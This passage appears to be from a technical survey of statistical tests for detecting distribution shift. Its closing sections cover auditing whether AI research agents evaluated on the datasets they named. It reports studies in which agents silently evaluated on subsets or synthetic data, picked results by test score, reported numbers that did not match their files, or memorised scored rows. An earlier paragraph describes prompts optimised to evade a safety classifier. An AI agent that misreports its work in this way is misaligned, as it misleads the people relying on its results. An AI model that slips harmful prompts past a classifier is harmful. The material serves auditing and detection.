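For text, Leong tested KS on the scores of safety classifiers and MMD on their embeddings. The KS experiment used four classifiers and five sources of shifted prompts, such as paraphrases and known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. KS eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the shift had started and KS raised no alarm on a parallel stream without a shift. The other runs failed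 because of false alarms rather than missed shifts.

MMD detected all 120 shifts in a smaller experiment. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 10% across the classifiers, based on 30 windows for each, while the rate for KS ranged from 2% to 9.5%. Their detection delays are not comparable, because the MMD experiment examined only windows that lay entirely after the start of the shift. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the shift was large for both tests and the results don't show which is more sensitive.

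KS on the scores did fail on one kind of shift. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added text that an attack had optimised until DeBERTa scored them as safe. A KS test on DeBERTa's scores detected these prompts in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 14 of 40 on the scores of Llama Guard, a classifier the attack had not targeted. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, which is few for a window of 100 or 200, so these rates are only rough.

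KS on softmax outputs was good at detecting adversarial images in the 2019 comparison, but the attack used there affects the outputs differently. Leong's attack gives harmful prompts the same low scores as the harmless reference prompts, so the distribution of scores barely changes. The 2019 attack turned correct predictions into mistakes on images from the same classes as the reference sample, which can change the outputs considerably. Testing a classifier's outputs is therefore a good way to detect some attacks, but not those that make new data look normal to that classifier.

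### Which test the evidence favours

Few of these conclusions have support from more than one study. In the table, "one study" marks those that do not.

| Condition | Test the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large change in one table column | Per-feature KS | One study, on census data; MMD ran with an unsuitable default kernel |
| Noise or selection bias in a table | Per-feature KS or a random-forest domain classifier | One study, on 21 datasets; MMD not tested |
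| Change in label shares, with an accurate label classifier | BBSD | Three studies, on digits, tables and medical images; no advantage over MMD in the 2019 image experiments |
| Change in the relation between features, or between inputs and labels | MMD, with the labels included if they may be involved | Two studies, both on artificial data |
| Mixed shifts in small images | KS on softmax outputs, or a domain classifier chosen by AutoML if there is enough data | One study for each test, on the same simulated shifts |
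| Strong label drift in a very large table that varies naturally | MMD with random Fourier features and a threshold from unchanged periods | One study, with one run per scenario |
| About 1% of labels changed in such a table | None of the five tests tried | One study |
| Harmful prompts in a stream of harmless ones | KS on scores or MMD on embeddings, with no clear winner | One study |
| Unknown kind of shift | BBSD together with per-feature KS for tables, or with MMD on embeddings for images | One study for each type of data |

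## When a detected difference matters

A test that rejects p = q shows that two datasets differ, but not that they differ by much or that the difference changes a model's score. If the wildlife site starts storing its photos as JPEGs, a domain classifier may separate old photos from new ones almost perfectly, while a model that identifies the animals scores the same on both. A difference that is hard to detect can also lower the score. Suppose 5% of the new photos show foxes, which the model always gets wrong, and none of the old ones do. The score falls by almost five points, but no domain classifier can exceed 52.5% accuracy.

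A shift is harmful if it lowers a model's performance. This depends on the model as well as the data, so comparing the two datasets alone cannot show whether a shift is harmful. Two image benchmarks, neither altered to create a shift, show that the ease of detecting a shift can be a poor indication of how much it lowers performance.

### The sixes in MNIST

Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images and traced it at least partly to the digit 6. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (5% divided by the 784 pixels).

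The result holds even if the experimenters picked the digit after looking at the data. Inspecting ten digits and testing the most suspicious one amounts to running ten times as many tests, which lowers the threshold by another factor of ten, to about 6 × 10⁻⁶. That is still more than 20,000 times the p-value.

However, correcting for the number of tests does not account for dependence between images. Each writer contributed many digits to MNIST, and its creators put different writers in the training and test sets. One person's sixes resemble each other, so the KS formula gives a p-value that is too small.

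The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the difference. If the comparison used all of MNIST's 5,918 training sixes and 958 test sixes, the p-value corresponds to a KS gap of about 0.12 in a single pixel. With 100 sixes on each side, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift harmless to their classifier.

### Labelling the most unusual images

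Rabanser and colleagues judged whether a shift was harmful using a heuristic that needs a few labels. Someone labels the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample, and the tester compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the reference data. The shift counts as harmful if accuracy drops by more than the user tolerates. Rabanser and colleagues report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images in the sample, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

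Using the heuristic, the experimenters judged only one of two detectable shifts to be harmful. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, the reference sample showed each object from angles of 0° to 175° and the new sample from 180° to 355°. The classifier's accuracy did not fall, and the experimenters concluded that it could safely be deployed on the new views. When they rotated, moved and zoomed MNIST digits by medium amounts, accuracy on the top-ranked images was far below the reference accuracy, so they classed that shift as harmful.

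Accuracy on the top-ranked images can be very different from accuracy on the whole new sample. Suppose 10% of the new photos are blurred, and the model is right on half of those and on 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, a drop of 4.5 points, but if the top-ranked images are all blurred, accuracy on them drops by 45 points. Labelling 100 photos chosen at random would give an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, with a standard error of about three points. The heuristic is more useful for checking whether the model can handle the images that changed most.

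### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1

For years, researchers chose image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 test images, so the best scores might have come partly from overfitting to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set as close to the original distribution as they could (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of models. The follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on a new test set for ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

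Recent models lost less than older ones on the new test set, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If familiarity with the old images were the main cause of the drop, recent models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the models' sensitivity to "minute natural variations in the data distribution".

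Liu and colleagues tested whether the images themselves differ. They trained each test on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from CIFAR-10.1, then ran it on another 1,031 from each. Together, the two samples used every image in CIFAR-10.1. The table gives each test's average rejection rate at the 5% level over ten repetitions.

| Test | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| MMD with a deep kernel | 74.4% |
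| ME (mean embeddings at optimised locations) | 58.8% |
| C2ST, average scores | 52.9% |
| C2ST, accuracy | 45.2% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel, optimised bandwidth | 31.6% |
| SCF (a similar comparison at optimised frequencies) | 17.1% |

All six rates are well above 5%, which is good evidence of a difference. But the ten repetitions reuse the same 2,031 images from CIFAR-10.1, so they are not independent experiments, and any chance peculiarity of those images would affect all ten repetitions. In the table, an accuracy-based C2ST missed the difference more than half of the time, so it is not surprising that the one run by CIFAR-10.1's creators did not reject the null hypothesis.

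The accuracy drop is stronger evidence than any of these tests. Liu and colleagues point out that if the models are independent of the original test images, the drop shows that the joint distribution of images and labels differs. For accuracies a and b on n and m images, the standard error of the difference is

√( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m )

If a model scores 95% on 10,000 old images and 91% on 2,031 new ones, its accuracy has dropped by about six standard errors. This comparison requires only knowing whether the model was right on each image, and it measures the harm directly.

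The difference detected in MNIST had a very small p-value but did not reduce accuracy. Most of the tests often missed the difference in CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

A copy of a benchmark can be harder than the original even if its makers match the two carefully. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how this happened with ImageNet-V2, the new ImageNet test set. Its creators chose images to match the original's distribution of selection frequency, the share of human judges who agree that an image shows a given class. But they could only estimate each image's true selection frequency, because a limited number of people judged it.

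For example, suppose that 90% of judges would accept a clear photo and 60% an unclear one, and that ten judges see each photo. In the old collection 90% of the photos are clear, but only 30% of the candidates for the new one are. Among the old photos that exactly eight of the ten judges accepted, nearly all are clear, and their true selection frequency averages 88%. Among the candidates with the same score, more than half are unclear photos that by chance got more acceptances than expected, and the average is 72%. The measured frequencies are the same, but the new photos are harder. Such a bias can account for part of an accuracy drop without any change in what the pictures are about. The paper demonstrates this for ImageNet-V2, but the causes of the drop on CIFAR-10.1 may be different.

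### Detectron: whether other classifiers can disagree

New data often have no labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a test called Detectron for this situation. It trains additional classifiers of the same type as the model to agree with the model on its training data but disagree with it on as many of the new photos as possible. If the model learned from daylight photos and the new photos also show animals in daylight, the classifiers can rarely disagree with the model on the new photos without also disagreeing with it on the training data. If the new photos show animals at night, many classifiers that agree with the model on daylight photos can give different answers, and the training data provide no reason to prefer the model's answers to theirs.

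Detectron gives each disagreement with the model on the m new photos a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than agreeing on one more training photo. It trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the new photos where all earlier ones agree with the model. The statistic is the share of new photos on which at least one classifier disagrees. To set the threshold, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times with reference samples of the same size, and it rejects if the share for the new photos exceeds the 95th percentile of the reference shares. Since the reference samples go through the same training, the tester doesn't have to split the new sample as in a C2ST. A second version replaces the share with entropy, which measures how evenly the classifiers' average probabilities are spread over the classes.

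Ginsberg and colleagues drew 100 small samples from CIFAR-10.1 for each sample size and measured how often each test rejected:

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Ensemble of ordinary classifiers, entropy | 33% | 52% | 68% |
| BBSD | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 24% | 10% | 5% |
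| C2ST | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Detectron did better with 50 images than the deep kernel did with more than 2,000 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Detectron can use the model's large labelled training set, whereas a deep kernel or a C2ST has to learn the difference from the new images. Power should not fall as the sample grows, but the deep kernel's detection rate does, so its 24% rate with ten images probably reflects unstable training or a poor threshold.

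An ensemble of ordinary classifiers did nearly as well as Detectron with 10 and 20 images, so training the classifiers to disagree contributed little there. That training made a large difference on images of tissue samples from different hospitals. With 10 images, the entropy version of Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary ensemble.

The evidence that Detectron measures harm is indirect. Its threshold comes from data without a shift, so a rejection formally shows only that the data differ. In the CIFAR experiments, as the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the images where all classifiers still agreed, which suggests that the images they disagreed on were often ones the model got wrong. But all three shifts in the main comparison lower accuracy, so it shows that Detectron detects harmful shifts but doesn't test whether it ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg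 and colleagues also warn that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the model's type is poorly suited to the task. Training the new classifiers for too long is another risk, because they then learn to disagree on everything, including the reference samples.

### Tracking a model's error

If labels for some of the new data arrive, even late, a tester can examine the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the null hypothesis

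R_T ≤ R_S + ε

where R_S is the model's long-run error rate on the reference data, R_T its error rate on the new data, and ε the increase that the user will tolerate. A shift that lowers the error rate, or raises it by less than ε, satisfies the null hypothesis however obvious the change in the data is.

The test first computes an upper confidence bound on R_S from labelled reference data. It then updates a lower confidence bound on R_T as labelled new points arrive, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, whereas an ordinary confidence bound is valid for one check at a planned sample size. The user can therefore check it after every photo, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

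Using the upper bound makes the alarm more cautious. In one simulation with 1,000 reference points, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With that margin, if the measured error rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm requires evidence that the new error rate exceeds 17.5%.

If the data keep changing, the test uses the running risk, which is the average error rate over all new points so far. A long good period can then hide a sudden deterioration. If the error rate is 10% for 5,000 photos and then jumps to 30%, the average does not pass 17.5% until another 3,000 photos have arrived. Starting a new test at every time step avoids this, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. At the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting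 Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same running risk and aims for earlier detection.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean MNIST digits and tested whether its error rate rose by more than 10 points on altered ones. Moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, while blurring them or drawing a zigzag over them was not, even though moving them is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a person.

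Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the performance measure. For CIFAR-10, the experimenters used a model that gives each image a set of possible labels, with the sets built to contain the right label at least 90% of the time. They added three levels of fog and counted a 5-point drop in this rate, called coverage, as harmful. Only the densest fog was consistently harmful, and fog did less damage when they built the model for 95% coverage, which makes the sets larger. Both models received the same images, so a two-sample test on the images could not have shown this difference.

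### Testing whether two datasets are close enough

A tester who has no labels and no particular model in mind can still test whether two datasets differ by more than some tolerance, ε. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the null hypothesis that the distance between p and q is at most ε. Rejecting it is evidence that the datasets are too far apart.

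They suggest reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance", but a test on a small sample can fail to reject even when the difference exceeds the tolerance. Evidence of closeness requires a test whose null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds the tolerance, as in the equivalence tests by Liu and Gandy.

A permutation test cannot supply the threshold here. The null hypothesis allows p and q to differ, but shuffling mixes them and produces two groups with a true distance of zero. The shuffled distances would be too small, and the test would reject pairs that are within tolerance. Zhou and colleagues use a normal approximation instead and reject at the 5% level if the estimated distance exceeds

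ε + 1.645 σ/√m

where m is the number of points per sample and σ measures the random variation of the estimate.

Their distance is a rescaled MMD. Two pairs of distributions can have the same MMD although one pair is easier to tell apart, typically because its points lie closer together within each distribution. For a Gaussian kernel, the rescaled distance is

MMD² / (4 − E k(X, X′) − E k(Y, Y′))

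The denominator is smaller when points from the same distribution are similar, so concentrated distributions get a larger distance. In the camera-fault example, MMD² was about 0.15 and the average similarity within each sample was 0.684, so the distance is 0.15/2.63, or about 0.06.

Zhou and colleagues set ε to the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. For example, models trained on ImageNet also work well on Pascal VOC, another image collection, so the distance between those two can serve as ε. Without such a pair, the tester can add increasing amounts of noise to one dataset and use the distance produced by the largest amount that still seems negligible. The kernel has to stay the same, since distances from different kernels are not comparable.

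The experiments give mixed support for using this distance to predict harm. The first compared ImageNet with four variants, using features from ResNet-50, a standard image network. Zhou and colleagues report that the results agree with the network's accuracy gaps, which were 0.529 for a set of sketches and 0.751 for ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-V2 figure is implausible. ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of the original ImageNet test images correctly, so a gap of 0.751 would mean that it gets nearly every ImageNet-V2 image wrong. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* found drops of 11 to 14 points. A mismatch in the numbering of the classes could produce the 0.751 figure. Until someone explains it, agreement with these gaps is weak evidence that the distance predicts harm.

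Another experiment avoids the problem by using confidence instead of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how much the network's average confidence differed between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and divided them into ten groups. They set ε using the fourth group and tested each group with 150 images per sample. The test rejected about 5% of the time or less for the fourth group and those with smaller confidence gaps, and more often for groups with larger gaps. The distance therefore tracked a change in the model's behaviour without labels, although a change in confidence need not mean a change in accuracy.

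### What each method requires

| Method | Labels for the new data | Access to the model | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling heuristic of Rabanser and colleagues | A few, for selected images | Its predictions | The model does badly on the images most typical of the new sample |
| Detectron | None | The model, its labelled training data and the means to train similar ones | The data differ, probably where the model's answers are unreliable |
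| Risk tracking by Podkopaev and Ramdas | Some, possibly late | Its predictions | The error rate has risen by more than the tolerance |
| Closeness test by Zhou and colleagues | None | None, but images need a network that computes features | The distributions are further apart than the tolerance |

The heuristic and risk tracking also need labelled reference data to establish the model's normal accuracy.

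All tests that use only the inputs, including Detectron and the closeness test, miss a pure concept shift, such as a decision to count foxes as dogs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests whether a model's errors have increased, but it also misses this kind of shift because it computes its alarm from the inputs alone. Risk tracking can detect the change once enough photos with the new labels arrive.

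## Checking whether an agent used the evaluation set it named

Two-sample tests can also help check a research paper's description of its data. Some AI agents now carry out whole research projects, in which a language model plans an experiment, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper that reports a score on a named evaluation set. The claimed set is the data the agent says it used, and the used set is the data on which it computed the reported score. The two should be identical unless the agent states in the paper that it used only a subset.

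### Undisclosed subsets and self-made data

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found cases where an agent had not used the evaluation set it named. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from a task description to a finished paper without human help. The language models behind such systems may already have seen any public benchmark, so the researchers invented a new task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each data point is a sequence of coloured shapes labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, a rule might accept a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red.

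The benchmark had 20,000 sequences for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test data or in all three parts. A method that hasn't seen the test labels can't predict which ones were flipped, so even if it has learned the rule perfectly, it should score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Each system completed 20 runs.

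Neither system trained on the test data, but the code showed that two of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist v2's did not use the benchmark as provided. Agent Laboratory evaluated on a subset in run 16 and created a synthetic dataset in run 11, and neither paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist v2 took a subset or made new data in runs 3, 7, 8, 11 and 13, although its instructions included a script for loading the full benchmark. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change. In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason, so these cases look more like shortcuts than attempts to deceive.

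A shortcut that raises the test score is also more likely to reach the final paper. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues had each system choose the best of five versions of a project. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the version with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%.

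They also measured how well a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) could detect four faults: an unsuitable choice of benchmark, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selection of results by their test scores. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51.4% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code.

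An undisclosed subset was not one of the four faults, so these figures do not measure how well the auditor detects one. The experimenters also inserted some of the faults by hand. Even with logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the faultless projects. If it had the same error rates for undisclosed changes of data, and 7 out of 40 papers contained such a change, only about a third of the papers it flagged would contain one.

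Audits of newer systems confirm that papers and files often disagree, but they don't count changes of evaluation set separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 papers and compared the reported results with the output files. They found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers about the same average score as human submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Reviewers that also saw the code and logs gave all three agents lower scores, but because these were different reviewers, access to the files may not explain the whole drop.

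The files an agent leaves often don't contain enough evidence to decide whether it used the evaluation set it named. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, checked a similar question, whether AI systems had run the methods they described. Among 114 such claims from three existing systems, the audit confirmed two mismatches and left 86 cases undecided for lack of evidence. The paper's own system, XCIENTIST, is designed to keep the records needed for this check. Among its 122 claims, the audit confirmed one mismatch and left seven undecided.

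### What the auditor holds

The right check depends on how much of the used set the auditor can see.

| What the auditor holds | Check | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The rows that the agent scored | Compare hashes, then match records | Misuse of the right rows |
| Transformed inputs or embeddings | Transform the claimed set in the same way and match records, or else run a two-sample test | Removal of a few rows, if only a two-sample test is possible |
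| Predictions or labels | Match them in order, or else use BBSD or a chi-squared test | A changed set with the usual class shares, if the order is lost |
| Only the score | Compare it with the score expected on the claimed set | Any change smaller than the sampling error |

Systems differ in the files they leave behind. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compares several systems in a test where audit agents look for 25 falsified claims among 50. One system, Kosmos, provided 50 separate packages with notebooks, transcripts and output files. A plain coding agent left a single unstructured directory with its logs, code and data.

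### Matching the rows

An auditor who has the scored rows can compare file hashes instead of running a statistical test. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and in practice two different files never produce the same string. If the file the agent used has the same hash as the published file for the set it named, the two files are identical.

Different hashes prove much less, because changing the order of the columns also changes the hash. The auditor then matches individual records by putting all rows into one standard format, hashing each row, and counting how often each hash occurs in each set. This gives a list of missing, extra and duplicated rows. For a subset like the one in Agent Laboratory's run 16, every used row would have a match, but some claimed rows would be missing. For synthetic data like that in run 11, few or none of the used rows would match.

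The hashes have to come from the rows that were scored. If an agent loads the full benchmark and then discards part of it, the file on disk still has the right hash. Storing a hash of each row next to the model's prediction would solve this.

It is also better to do the matching with ordinary code than with a language model. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted faults in 120-row tables and had language models look for them. The main auditor flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which one column was out of order relative to the others. Both faults can be found only by comparing many rows.

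Comparing records can't reveal an error that they all share. In another of Dong's experiments, a program traced each number in a report back to the results file and the run log. It caught all 49 reports with an inconsistency, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three places. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the result from the code. An agent that scores one set of rows and logs another could also pass this check, so the log should come from the evaluation software rather than the agent.

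Even a perfect match does not show how the agent used the rows. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the rows that determined its score.

### Drawing random subsets of the claimed set

The usual two-sample tests treat both datasets as random samples from wider distributions, but a benchmark is a fixed list of rows. If an agent claims to have used the whole benchmark, its rows should match that list exactly. There is no sampling error to allow for, so any difference contradicts the claim.

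An agent that honestly evaluates on a random subset uses n of the N rows, each at most once. The null hypothesis is then that the used rows are a random subset of the claimed set, and the auditor can simulate it:

1. Choose a statistic and compute it for the used rows and the claimed set.
2. Draw n rows at random from the claimed set, without replacement, and compute the same statistic for them.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 999 times.
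4. Calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with the random subsets in place of the shuffles.

Testing the used rows against the whole claimed set as if the two were independent samples sets the threshold too high, because the used rows belong to both. Suppose the statistic is the difference between the two averages of some feature whose variance is σ². The variance of this difference would be

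σ² (1/n + 1/N) for independent samples

σ² (1/n − 1/N) for a random subset

With N = 10,000 and n = 500, the first value is only about 10% larger than the second. With n = 5,000, it is three times as large, and a test designed for a false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 0.07%. The test also loses power as a result.

The random subsets have to follow the selection rule stated in the paper. If the agent says it took equally many rows from each class, the auditor's subsets should do the same. If it says it used the first 500 rows, only one subset fits that description, and the auditor can check it directly. In a file sorted by class, those 500 rows might all belong to one class and so fail the test for a random subset, even though the agent's description is true.

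### A worked example with labels

Suppose an agent names an evaluation set of 10,000 rows, with 1,000 in each of ten classes. It reports a score on a random subset of 500 rows, and the log contains only the labels of those rows. But the agent had removed half of one class, leaving 9,500 rows, before it drew the subset.

An honest subset has 50 labels per class on average. The actual subset has on average 500 × 500/9,500 = 26.3 labels from the reduced class and 52.6 from each of the others. In the chi-squared statistic, X², the missing rows contribute

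(26.3 − 50)²/50 + 9 × (52.6 − 50)²/50 ≈ 12.5

and random variation adds about 9, the number of degrees of freedom. The expected value is therefore about 21.5, compared with a threshold of 16.9 at the 5% level.

The test's power is about 70%, because X² varies from one subset to the next and does not always exceed the threshold. The threshold of 16.9 assumes that the labels are drawn independently, but drawing 500 of 10,000 rows without replacement reduces the variation by 5%. Setting the threshold from simulated subsets would lower it to about 16.1 and raise the power to about 75%. With 1,000 labels instead of 500, the power would be about 99%.

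The auditor can do better by testing the ten counts separately with a Bonferroni correction, because the change is concentrated in one class. With 500 labels, this has a power of about 85%. An auditor who suspected that class from the start could test its count alone, with a power of about 99%.

None of these tests can detect a changed set that has the usual class shares. For example, an agent could remove the hardest rows of every class in equal numbers. Luo and colleagues' benchmark had only two labels, in equal numbers, so a synthetic dataset split evenly between "accept" and "reject" would also pass.

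Labels contain much more information if the log keeps them in their original order. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 labels from ten classes, so unless the file is sorted or otherwise patterned, a sequence of 20 logged labels that also occurs in the claimed set is practically never a coincidence. If the agent scored consecutive rows, an auditor can use such a match to find which part of the benchmark it used.

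If the log contains predictions instead of labels, the auditor can run the agent's model on the claimed set and compare the outputs, as in BBSD. The softmax probabilities are often different for every image, so the auditor may be able to match individual rows.

### Transformed inputs and embeddings

Many programs store only a processed version of the inputs, such as resized images or embeddings. If the auditor knows the processing steps and they are deterministic, the auditor can apply them to the claimed set and match the results against the stored records. Small rounding differences between computers can change a hash, so for embeddings the auditor should look for the closest match in the processed claimed set instead of an exact one.

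Two-sample tests are necessary when matching fails, for example because the agent added random noise or randomly cropped each image. The auditor must process the claimed set the same way, or the test would detect the difference in processing. The auditor can then compare the two sets of embeddings with an MMD test or a domain classifier.

Such a test has little power if the agent removed only a few rows. Lu and colleagues relate a domain classifier's accuracy to the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under two distributions. For samples of equal size, the accuracy can exceed 50% by at most half of this distance. Removing 5% of the rows, as in the worked example, creates a distance of 5%, so no classifier can be more than 52.5% accurate. If the auditor trains a classifier on half of the 500 used rows and half of 500 claimed rows, and tests it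 on the rest, even one that reached 52.5% accuracy would detect the change only about 30% of the time.

Tests are more likely to detect a substitution if the agent replaced the whole set with a similar one, for example by using CIFAR-10.1 after claiming CIFAR-10. The tests by Liu and colleagues detected this difference 17% to 74% of the time, and *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* reports strong results for its own test on the same pair. Anyone with the original images could settle the question almost immediately by record matching, because CIFAR-10.1 consists of newly collected photos.

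If the log has both inputs and labels, the auditor can also look for changes to the labels. For example, an agent might keep all the images but correct labels it considers wrong. The auditor can use Maia Polo and colleagues' separate tests for the inputs, the labels and the input-label pairs. A difference found only in the pairs would indicate that the agent had altered some labels without changing how often each one occurs.

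### Checking only the score

Some scores are impossible on the claimed set. An accuracy on 500 questions must be a multiple of 0.2%, so an agent that reports exactly 71.3% did not score all 500 questions once each. In Luo and colleagues' results, 17 of Agent Laboratory's 20 test scores are multiples of 0.1 percentage points, whereas on 10,000 rows only about one in ten should be. The agent may have used fewer rows in some of these runs, or it may have rounded its results to one decimal.

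If the score is possible, the auditor needs to know what the method should score on the claimed set, usually by running it again. For full use of the benchmark, a method without randomness has to reproduce the reported score exactly. If the method has accuracy a on the claimed set, its accuracy on an honest random subset has a standard error of

√( a(1 − a)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

In the worked example, suppose the method is right on 80% of all rows but only 50% of the rows in the reduced class. Dropping half of that class raises the method's overall accuracy to 81.6%. For a subset of 500 rows, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so an increase of 1.6 points would usually go unnoticed.

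For the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the ceiling of 80% or 70% can replace a second run. If they flipped each label independently, the share of flipped labels among 10,000 test rows varies by chance, which gives the ceiling a standard error of 0.40 percentage points at 80% or 0.46 at 70%. The table applies this check to the seven runs that did not use the benchmark as provided.

| System and run | Ceiling | Reported accuracy | Distance from ceiling in standard errors |
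|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, run 11 | 70% | 66.00% | −8.7 |
| Agent Laboratory, run 16 | 70% | 71.00% | 2.2 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 3 | 80% | 80.30% | 0.8 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 7 | 80% | 100% | 50 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 8 | 80% | 100% | 50 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 11 | 70% | 97.48% | 60 |
| The AI Scientist v2, run 13 | 70% | 100% | 65 |

An honest evaluation on the full benchmark clearly could not have produced four of the scores. Run 16 of Agent Laboratory exceeds the ceiling by 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant at the 5% level for a single run but not after correcting for 40 runs. The other two scores are not suspicious, because one is within sampling error of the ceiling and the other is below it, as any imperfect method's score would be.

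An auditor who can compare the noisy test labels with the original ones can count the flipped labels and calculate the ceiling exactly. Even a score slightly above it would then be suspicious, but the score alone would not show what went wrong. Training on the test data could also produce a score of 100%, and Luo and colleagues had to read the code to find out that the systems had changed the data rather than trained on it.

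### Model Equality Testing

No published study appears to apply a shift test to an AI agent's evaluation data to check which set the agent used. Lu and colleagues apply a domain classifier to evaluation data, but only to check whether two road tests are comparable. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a language model's developers trained it on a certain dataset. The method trains the model further on part of that dataset and measures how much the model's answers change. A KS test then compares these changes with those for data the model was certainly never trained on.

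The closest precedent is a test of which language model a company is running. Many companies sell access to models through an API, which receives a prompt and returns the model's text. Customers can't see whether the company is running the advertised model or a modified version that is cheaper to operate. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor runs the advertised model independently to produce the reference sample, then sends the same prompts to the API to collect the new sample.

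The test uses the MMD with a simple kernel. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt,

k(y, y′) = number of positions where y and y′ have the same token

where a token is a word or part of a word. Answers to different prompts get a similarity of 0. To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues draw both samples from the advertised model 1,000 times and compute the MMD each time. This corresponds to drawing random subsets of a claimed set, except that a model can produce as many new answers as the auditor wants, while a benchmark has a fixed number of rows.

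In the main experiments, the models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per answer and an average of ten answers per passage. The experimenters modified the models by either storing their numbers with lower precision, which saves memory, or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that later identifies it as the provider's. The median power over these changes was 77.4%, but power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

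Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Even when the test compared characters instead of tokens, which lowers its power, it detected every swap 100% of the time except those within the Llama family. For two closely related Llama models, the power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models from nine providers in the summer of 2024. They considered both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version acceptable, so they rejected only if the API's texts differed significantly from both. This keeps the test's false-positive rate at or below the intended level but reduces its power. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The same rule could be useful when a benchmark has an original and a corrected edition and the paper doesn't specify which one it used. The auditor should then reject only if the used rows are inconsistent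 with both editions.

The MMD only moderately predicted how much a model's performance had changed. On a set of programming problems, differences in the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences. Some pairs of models had a large MMD despite having almost the same accuracy, often because both failed nearly all the problems but in different ways.

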